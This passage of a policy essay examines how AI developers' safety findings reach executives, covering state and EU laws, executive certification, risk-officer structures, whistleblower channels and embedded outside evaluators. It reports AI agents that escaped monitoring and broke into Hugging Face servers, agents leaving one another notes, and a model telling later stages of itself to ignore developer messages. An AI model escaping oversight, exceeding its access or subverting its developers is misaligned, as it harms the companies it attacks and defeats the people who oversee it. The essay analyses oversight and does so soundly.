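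New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the Act gives developers much less time to report incidents than California's law does. In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act, and most large developers meet them by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

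| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the results | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The EU's AI Office |
| When | By release | By release | Before release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
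| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Must a named person read or sign the results? | No | No | No |

The EU's fines are the only ones likely to worry a large company. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. Legislators cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million shortly before they passed the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

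The last row of the table matters most for neglect. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments when deciding on a release, but not to say who reviews them. The only documents its officers and directors must receive are reports that staff make through an internal channel. The EU code goes a little further. According to the law firm BCLP, it calls for senior managers to oversee these risks where appropriate. But a manager can oversee a risk without having read a particular evaluation result.

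A summary can also leave out the finding, so a chief executive who read the whole published report might still not know that the success rate had doubled.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A transparency report, which is due at release, would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. But the summaries are confidential, so journalists and customers can't question the company about their contents, and the company only has to summarize assessments it has made.

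The deadline for reporting incidents has a similar gap. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has no deadline to meet.

The most promising part of SB 53 may be its requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI's framework required the chief executive to read the Capabilities Report, skipping it would be illegal. But the same requirement gives a company a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did so in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI's older rules commit it to working with outsiders on evaluations, for example, while the new ones say it "may" seek their input. The new rules still rely on the older ones in places, so it isn't clear how much of the older ones a court could enforce.

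### Making executives sign

American company law has a more direct way to make executives look. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally sign a certification for every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that the accounts are fair. They must also have set up controls to bring important information to them, recently checked whether those controls work, and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness. Under another section, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

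The words "as far as they know" would protect an executive who knew nothing, but the statement about controls makes ignorance harder to defend. A version for AI companies might require the chief executive to certify, before each release, that she had read the main safety results and had made sure that alarming ones would reach her. She would probably ask her deputies to sign similar statements to her, as many executives do under Sarbanes-Oxley. A team lead who had to sign one might hesitate before summarizing a doubled success rate as "some uplift".

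Research suggests that Sarbanes-Oxley changed companies' behaviour, though not always as Congress intended. The accounting researchers Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that companies increasingly used accounting judgements to manipulate their profits until 2002, then did so much less. But to reach their profit targets, companies also began to rely more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, that are harder for an auditor to object to. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of signatures from that of the law's other parts or the shock of the scandals.

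A government order in the summer of 2002 gives a narrower test, because it required the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts, most of them by the same day in August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no difference in share price reactions between companies that certified on time and those that didn't. Hirtle (2006) studied only 42 banking groups and found that their shares rose when their chief executives certified, especially at banks that outsiders found hard to understand. AI developers are also hard to understand from outside, so Hirtle's result may be more relevant. Neither study measured whether the executives read anything more carefully.

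Richard Scrushy's trial shows that ignorance can still succeed as a defence. He ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and he was the first chief executive charged with falsely certifying accounts under the Act. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

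Executives may also suffer for being candid. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) studied companies that had probably had weak controls, because they later had to correct their accounts. Companies that had admitted the weakness beforehand were more likely to face lawsuits and other penalties than those that hadn't. A safety certificate could fail in the same way if regulators used it mainly against the companies that filled it in honestly.

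California came close to adopting a version of this for AI. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. The statement would have had to describe how the officer checked compliance, including which materials they reviewed. An early draft made a false statement perjury, but the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones after companies objected. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, does not require a signature.

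New York might be able to add a signature requirement without a new law. The Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, already makes the heads of banks and insurers sign a yearly statement on cybersecurity. It can also write rules under the RAISE Act, but it is unclear whether those rules could require a signature.

A chief executive could certify less about a safety evaluation than about a set of accounts, because accountants have detailed rules on what counts as profit, while experts still disagree about what a model's score on a virology test implies. She could honestly certify that she had read the results and recorded her reasons for releasing the model, but not that it was safe. That would still be enough to show whether she had neglected a finding or overruled it.

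### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The main objection to disclosure duties is that a company can avoid disclosing bad results by not testing. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed this argument in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

Suppose a product sells for 100 if its maker can show it is safe, 60 if nobody has tested it, and 20 if a test has shown it is dangerous. The product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a test costs 5. If the company is allowed to withhold a bad result, and buyers infer nothing from its silence, it can sell a dangerous product for the same 60 as an untested one.

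| | Product is safe | Product is dangerous | Average, after the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, and may stay silent | 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Tests, and must disclose | 100 | 20 | 55 |
| Doesn't test | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the company may stay silent about the result, it tests, because it gets 75 by testing and 60 by not testing. If it must disclose the result, it gets only 55 by testing, so it doesn't test. Making the test cheaper wouldn't change this. Even if the test cost 1, the company would get 59, still less than 60, because a good result gains it 40 and a bad one loses it 40. The law is meant to inform buyers, but it leaves them knowing less, because under the old rule they learned which products were safe.

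If buyers assume that a silent company is hiding bad results, the company gets only 20 by staying silent and does better by testing, which brings 55. But a disclosure law can remove this suspicion. Buyers who trust the law will reason that a company with bad results would have had to publish them, so a silent company must not have tested, and they will keep paying 60.

A duty to disclose therefore needs a duty to test. In this example, the penalty for not testing doesn't need to be large, because the company gains only 5 by not testing. If regulators catch one untested release in ten, a fine of just over 50 is enough. Ensuring that the test is good is harder. If a company can satisfy the law with a test that costs 1 and never finds anything, and buyers can't tell the difference, it will sell every product for 100 and keep 99. Polinsky and Shavell also found that the problem disappears if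 the company has to pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless, because it then gains nothing by staying quiet about a danger.

The model fits AI developers imperfectly. People who use a chatbot to write emails may not pay less for it because it can also give out dangerous information about viruses, and most of the harm would fall on strangers. If a bad result doesn't affect sales, publishing it costs the company little, so the duty doesn't discourage testing, but it also puts little pressure on leaders. A developer is more likely to lose money because a bad result delays the release or requires expensive safeguards. This is close to the choice facing a leader who would have to hold a model back if she looked.

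The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, in addition to its disclosure duties. California and New York have a weaker testing duty. Their laws require a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and then to do what it described, so the developer decides how demanding the testing is. Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further and require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice incidents such as break-ins. Developers would then have to look for incidents as well as report them, which would close the gap in the 15-day deadline. OpenAI was already adding such monitoring, so the requirement would presumably cost its rivals more.

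### Have developers complied?

Before 2026, developers' only disclosure commitments were voluntary. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling that first release experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and expanded it at the end of April. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a card and published one about six weeks later. Before it did, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but nobody outside could check.

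The first dispute under SB 53 involved a model whose system card was published on time. OpenAI released the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) with the model on 5 February and, for the first time, treated a model as having High ability in cybersecurity. Its framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments, said the company had launched the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026). It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was "confident in our compliance".

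Disclosure partly worked here, since a small group of outsiders compared two public documents and made OpenAI explain itself within days. But OpenAI was explaining what its own sentence meant, and a developer with a vaguer framework would have had even less to explain. The dispute also has little to do with neglect, because OpenAI had examined the finding and the disagreement was over what it had to do next.

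The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in SB 53. The state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An incident in which agents break into another company's servers and steal its code may therefore not count. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

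California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped.

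OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major developer had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit also suggests how much a company can leave out when it decides what to disclose. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The two numbers may be based on different definitions of an incident, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. The state also complains that OpenAI refused to give details of them all.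 Somebody at OpenAI had to count the incidents to answer the investigators, and it would be useful to know whether any executive had seen the total before the state asked for it.

The state wants only $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the nonprofit and the company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged practices and an order to change them. Unlike SB 53, such an order could name the executive who has to read future warnings.

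## Would different reporting lines help?

A court or OpenAI's own leaders could name the executive who has to read the company's warnings. The leaders could go further and change whom the testers report to. At OpenAI, the leaders who decide on releases also appoint the group that reviews the findings. Banks and NASA have both tried to give the people who look for risks more independence, with mixed results.

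### Three lines of defence

Many banks divide the work into what they call three lines of defence. The people who take risks also manage them from day to day, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, adapted this model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). In the invented case of the model that doubled people's success at rescuing a laboratory culture, it might work like this:

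| Line | Who | Reports to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers and product managers | Chief executive | Build the model and fix the faults that testers find |
| Second | Safety testers and risk managers | Chief risk officer | Run the study and advise on whether the doubled rate should delay the release |
| Third | Internal auditors | Board | Check whether the doubled rate reached the chief executive and how she responded |

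A chief risk officer is a senior executive whose main job is managing risk. She would normally report to the chief executive, but she could also speak to the directors without asking permission, and ideally only the board could dismiss her. The role is much less useful if she has another job with conflicting goals. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer, the "responsible scaling officer" who oversees its safety framework. He understood the models very well, but he was overseeing the risks of research he helped to lead.

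Internal auditors work for the board, so a chief executive can't shorten their report. They would pick some findings at random and trace each one from the tester's records to the final decision. Suppose leaders neglect 10 of the 200 findings their testers produce in a year. An auditor who traces 20 findings has a 66% chance of catching at least one neglected finding, and tracing 50 raises the chance to 95%. The audit might come too late to change the decision about a particular model, but the directors would learn that leaders were neglecting findings. Executives who expected an audit would also have a reason to write down why they approved each release.

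Schuett argued for internal auditors in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), but he warned that they slow work down, that executives can win them over, and that they help only if they can recognise a bad practice. Few auditors could judge whether three days is long enough to test a model for deception, but they could find out whether anyone opened the evaluation report.

In 2023, Schuett and six colleagues surveyed AI experts from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 practices. They approached 92 people, and 51 replied. On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 practices, including a chief risk officer, a risk committee of the board, and an internal audit team independent of senior management. This is weak support for any one practice, because nobody had to choose between, say, an audit team and more testers. Many of the experts presumably also knew more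 about AI than about running a company.

The EU's code of practice has since adopted much of the same design. Regulators presume that a developer has assigned responsibility properly if a board committee or similar body oversees severe risks, executives such as the head of research manage them, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work. The monitoring executive must not run research or product development. Someone must also assure the board that this arrangement works, with support from internal auditors "or equivalent". Developers may adapt these requirements to their own structure.

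OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only part of this list. It gives oversight for EU purposes to the directors of an Irish subsidiary. Important changes to the framework go to them and to the nonprofit's safety committee, the SSC. The framework doesn't name the executive who monitors the risks or mention internal auditors for safety work. The public document is a summary, so the version for regulators may include more.

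### Risk officers at banks

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared banks' share returns and return on equity during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses.

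These results are encouraging, but they may reflect the board's caution rather than the reporting line, since a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and turn down reckless loans. Banks also differ from AI developers in having decades of data on how often borrowers default.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied 157 large banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks tended to hold more of the new, complicated derivatives that later caused trouble after they appointed chief risk officers. The researchers suggest that the risk officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and that traders policed themselves less once risk was somebody else's job. This is compatible with the more encouraging results of the other two studies, which measured risk officers' independence or status and not simply whether a bank employed one, because a weak risk officer may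 be worse than none.

A British parliamentary commission on banking standards also criticised the three lines of defence, concluding in 2013 that they had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security", partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

Paul Moore's experience at HBOS, a large British bank, fits that description. Moore was in charge of regulatory risk until the chief executive dismissed him in 2004. He later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the directors about the bank's aggressive sales culture before his dismissal. His successor came from sales. KPMG, an accountancy firm HBOS hired to investigate, rejected his complaint. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, but its worst losses came from lending to companies, which wasn't the main subject of his warnings, so the collapse doesn't by itself show that he was right.

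In 2010 Michael Roseman, the risk officer at the broker MF Global, told the chief executive, Jon Corzine, and the board that he was worried about the firm's growing bet on European government bonds. The directors sided with Corzine and raised the limit on the bet. Roseman left in early 2011, and the firm went bankrupt that October. The directors had understood his warning and overruled it, so a shorter reporting line wouldn't have changed their decision.

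### A safety team that can stop a release

A stronger proposal would give the safety team a veto. NASA moved in this direction after losing the shuttle Columbia. The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent engineering authority to decide on every waiver of a technical requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement, Lawrence Mulloy couldn't have waived the constraint on the O-rings himself.

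NASA's new arrangements were tested in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted "no-go" because more foam might break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, decided to launch anyway. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait in the space station for a rescue. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the main danger was to the vehicle and did not appeal. Discovery returned safely, but so did most shuttle flights, so the outcome doesn't prove that Griffin was right. However, unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew who objected and why.

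Scolese and O'Connor had votes, but Griffin could overrule them. With a veto, they could have grounded the shuttle. A safety team with that power at an AI developer would probably stop too many models, because people would blame it for every accident and rarely thank it for a release that went well. A veto also gives leaders a reason to replace whoever holds it. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the company's leaders for reappointment, so the group could use a veto only if its members were willing to risk their seats.

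A developer could instead let the chief executive overrule the safety team, but only in a signed note that gives her reasons and goes to the board the same day. She would have to read the finding to explain why she rejected it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can already stop a release, so it would only need the note to learn of the dispute.

### California's route around managers

All these arrangements depend on a company choosing to adopt them and on someone senior being willing to listen. In California, Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, added by SB 53 and reproduced by FindLaw, requires large developers to let certain employees report serious dangers or breaches of SB 53 anonymously, without going through their managers. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports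 and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company may withhold it from that person but must still share it with the others.

Quarterly reports can arrive too late during testing. Suppose OpenAI shared these reports with its directors on the last day of each calendar quarter. If someone on the team that saw the message board had reported it on 26 May, the directors would have heard by 30 June, a week before the tests restarted. A report made on 1 July might not have reached them until the end of September, long after the break-in.

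It isn't clear that anyone could have used the channel to report the message board. An employee must believe in good faith that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill more than 50 people. In May, an agent leaving notes on a server would hardly have seemed to meet that standard.

The channel is for "covered employees", whom LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This might mean a few people on the safety team or nearly everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. Other employees have some protection because California's general whistleblower law forbids companies from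 punishing staff who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, which now includes breaches of SB 53. But only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk and nobody has broken the law.

The law mostly excludes outside evaluators and contractors, even though developers often hire contractors to test models. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, write that legislators removed the protections for evaluators at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from warning the developer's board.

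Even covered employees could be left unprotected, because two different standards apply. They may use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief. Suppose a tester honestly but unreasonably misreads a virology score and reports it. If her manager works out who she is and demotes her, she may have no claim under this section, even if she used the channel correctly.

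Critics disagree about how much these gaps matter. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the definitions are so narrow that the law is almost unusable, and points out that it doesn't specify remedies such as back pay. LawAI is more positive, and considers "reasonable cause" a fairly generous standard. It criticises the state's fine of at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, but notes that an employee can also sue for damages.

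The rules for such a lawsuit are better for employees than Luskin's criticism suggests. An employee only has to show that her report was probably one of the reasons she was dismissed. The company then has to produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether other staff would otherwise be afraid to speak.

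Employees still have reason to worry about retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research by Kohn and others in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure doesn't establish that, because most people probably report internally first. If 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers reported internally and 90 of them suffered retaliation, while 10 of the 50 who reported externally did, internal reporting would account for 90% of the cases but be about half as risky.

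### OpenAI's own channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, lets a wider group raise concerns than California requires. It covers contractors as well as employees, and a concern doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths. Anyone worried about a model, or about gaps in how the company tests and launches it, can write anonymously to the compliance team. The team consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC.

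This review is meant to establish whether "the right decision makers" have made or are making the decision with enough information, which is close to asking whether they have neglected the finding. If they have considered it properly, compliance can close the matter even if the employee still disagrees. The policy would have suited someone who suspected that the message board had never reached the people handling incidents, but it would have been less useful to the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring and got an answer.

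The weakness of OpenAI's policy is that the compliance team decides whether a safety concern goes any higher. OpenAI promises people who report misconduct an acknowledgement within two business days and, in most cases, an update within 30 days, but the policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. It doesn't mention the quarterly reports to directors that California requires, though OpenAI may deal with those elsewhere.

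On 16 September, OpenAI added a procedure for handling misbehaviour by its models, announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that cases then go onto one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which often involve other companies, take longer. Legal or security obligations can delay publication on any track.

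OpenAI published six cases that day. In one, a model had left instructions for later stages of its own work to ignore messages from developers. The earliest case was from the previous October, about 11 months before the public learned of it. Deadlines of a few days could shorten such delays considerably, if staff flag cases promptly.

An OpenAI employee who thinks an incident should be disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers disagree. This gives the employee a reason to bring a finding to an executive, who would have trouble claiming later not to have heard of it. But the appeal only covers whether to publish, so an employee who wants to stop a test or delay a model needs another route. Executives also make the final decision, and they may have the most to lose from publication.

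### Did OpenAI break up its preparedness team?

Employees also need to know who deals with the kind of danger they have found, and OpenAI rearranged those jobs in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. This puts the first and second of the three lines under one boss. Safety staff may hear about problems earlier if they work closely with the people training models, but the vice-president can also settle a dispute between the two groups before the chief executive learns of it.

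In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had at the end of July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, OpenAI gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its planned share offering.

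OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had strong research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its story. Constantin's article first appeared without OpenAI's side, and a later note admits that its publisher should have asked for it.

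Neither account disputes that different people now lead the work on different dangers, but the two differ on whether those people still make up a team. The leadership of this work had already changed several times. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI reassigned its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024 and then put two other executives in charge, one of whom later left. In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising the job at $550,000 a year plus shares.

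The new arrangement could help a tester with a worrying biology result, because there is an obvious expert to tell. It could be worse for findings that don't fit a single subject. When agents began leaving one another notes in May, somebody might have called it a hacking problem, an alignment problem or a curiosity. If each subject leader assumes that a finding like this belongs to another, only Jain can notice it. In September she publicly cited poor results in alignment tests when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is at least some evidence that bad news reaches her.

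### The three dismissals

Staff also judge whether it is safe to speak up by what happens to their colleagues. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI called the investigation "thorough", according to *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026).

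Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. He had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, so talking to it was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. They argued that if behaviour that was normal a month earlier could now get someone dismissed, nobody at the company would know what was allowed. OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

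Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. A developer has secrets worth protecting, such as unpatched flaws in other companies' software, and careless handling of these could justify dismissing even a well-meaning employee. It may also have good reasons not to discuss former employees publicly. But the researchers' complaint that the rules were unclear is partly about what OpenAI tells its remaining staff, and the company could answer that without naming anyone.

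The new protections might not have helped them. Section 1107.1 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators, even ones the company has invited in. OpenAI's own policy protects people who raise concerns internally or with public authorities, but it also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who helps an evaluator therefore needs to know exactly what the company has authorised.

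The dismissals could also discourage people from reporting upwards. A tester deciding whether to criticise a launch schedule doesn't know what the three did, only that they worked on safety, that two of them had helped investigate the company's worst accident, and that they lost their jobs soon afterwards. She may decide to keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is completely true. But the three wrote that until then staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which counts in OpenAI's favour, since they had little reason to flatter it.

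Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until there was independent oversight. A precise rule would reassure staff more than a promise from Altman. OpenAI could write down which documents its researchers may show an outside evaluator, who must approve sharing the rest, and how quickly that person must answer.

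## Can outside evaluators get findings to the top?

An outside evaluator doesn't depend on the chief executive for her job, so she can deliver bad news that an employee might soften. If she can also publish her findings, the chief executive has a reason to read them before journalists do. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders, known in the field as embedded evaluators, work inside the company for weeks or months.

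Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, such as how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo wanted to do embedded evaluations itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but what happened with the message board supports it. No test of a finished model would have revealed that a team saw the board in May and that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about it.

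### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

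| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks in general, with six staff and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors | Its findings, minus sensitive material in agreed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and probably its monitoring later | Its findings, minus confidential material |
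| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice (six staff, four months) | Two reports, minus confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation (six weeks) | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some of what it learns, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

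According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides for itself whether something falls into a sensitive category. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could use, but the delay can also mean that a finding is published after the release it should have informed.

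Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and desks. METR relies on donors and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, an arrangement described in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better and has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December. Goodfire has a different kind of conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

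Transluce has the clearest route to OpenAI's directors. It takes disputes about access or redactions first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the SSC, the nonprofit's safety committee. If that doesn't work, it can approach the SSC directly. The SSC will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version and the results about internal models that Transluce is banned from publishing. The SSC is not known to have its own analysts. OpenAI has a common protocol for disputes, so the other three evaluators may have the same route. It is less clear whether METR can take a finding to Anthropic's board or trustees.

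### Can staff talk to the evaluators?

Evaluators often need an employee to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo is allowed to talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved.

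Suppose eight of a developer's 1,000 employees know about something like the message board. If evaluators interview 20 employees at random, they have about a 15% chance of meeting one of the eight. With 100 interviews, the chance rises to 57%. It would be much easier for one of the eight to walk over to the evaluators' desks. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list can approach Apollo's evaluators, but Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance with that employee. Someone who has just seen OpenAI dismiss Tomek Korbak, reportedly over how he communicated with METR, may decide not to approach the evaluators.

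Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps office rumours out of public reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Korbak called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but has so far fallen well short of that promise.

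Researchers at Nightingale have warned that limited access could leave Apollo without a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An executive who wants to go ahead could easily treat an inconclusive result as good news.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's work was under review by METR before METR began working inside the company. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR checks their arguments against evidence that includes unpublished material. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. By then, Anthropic had sent METR a revised version.

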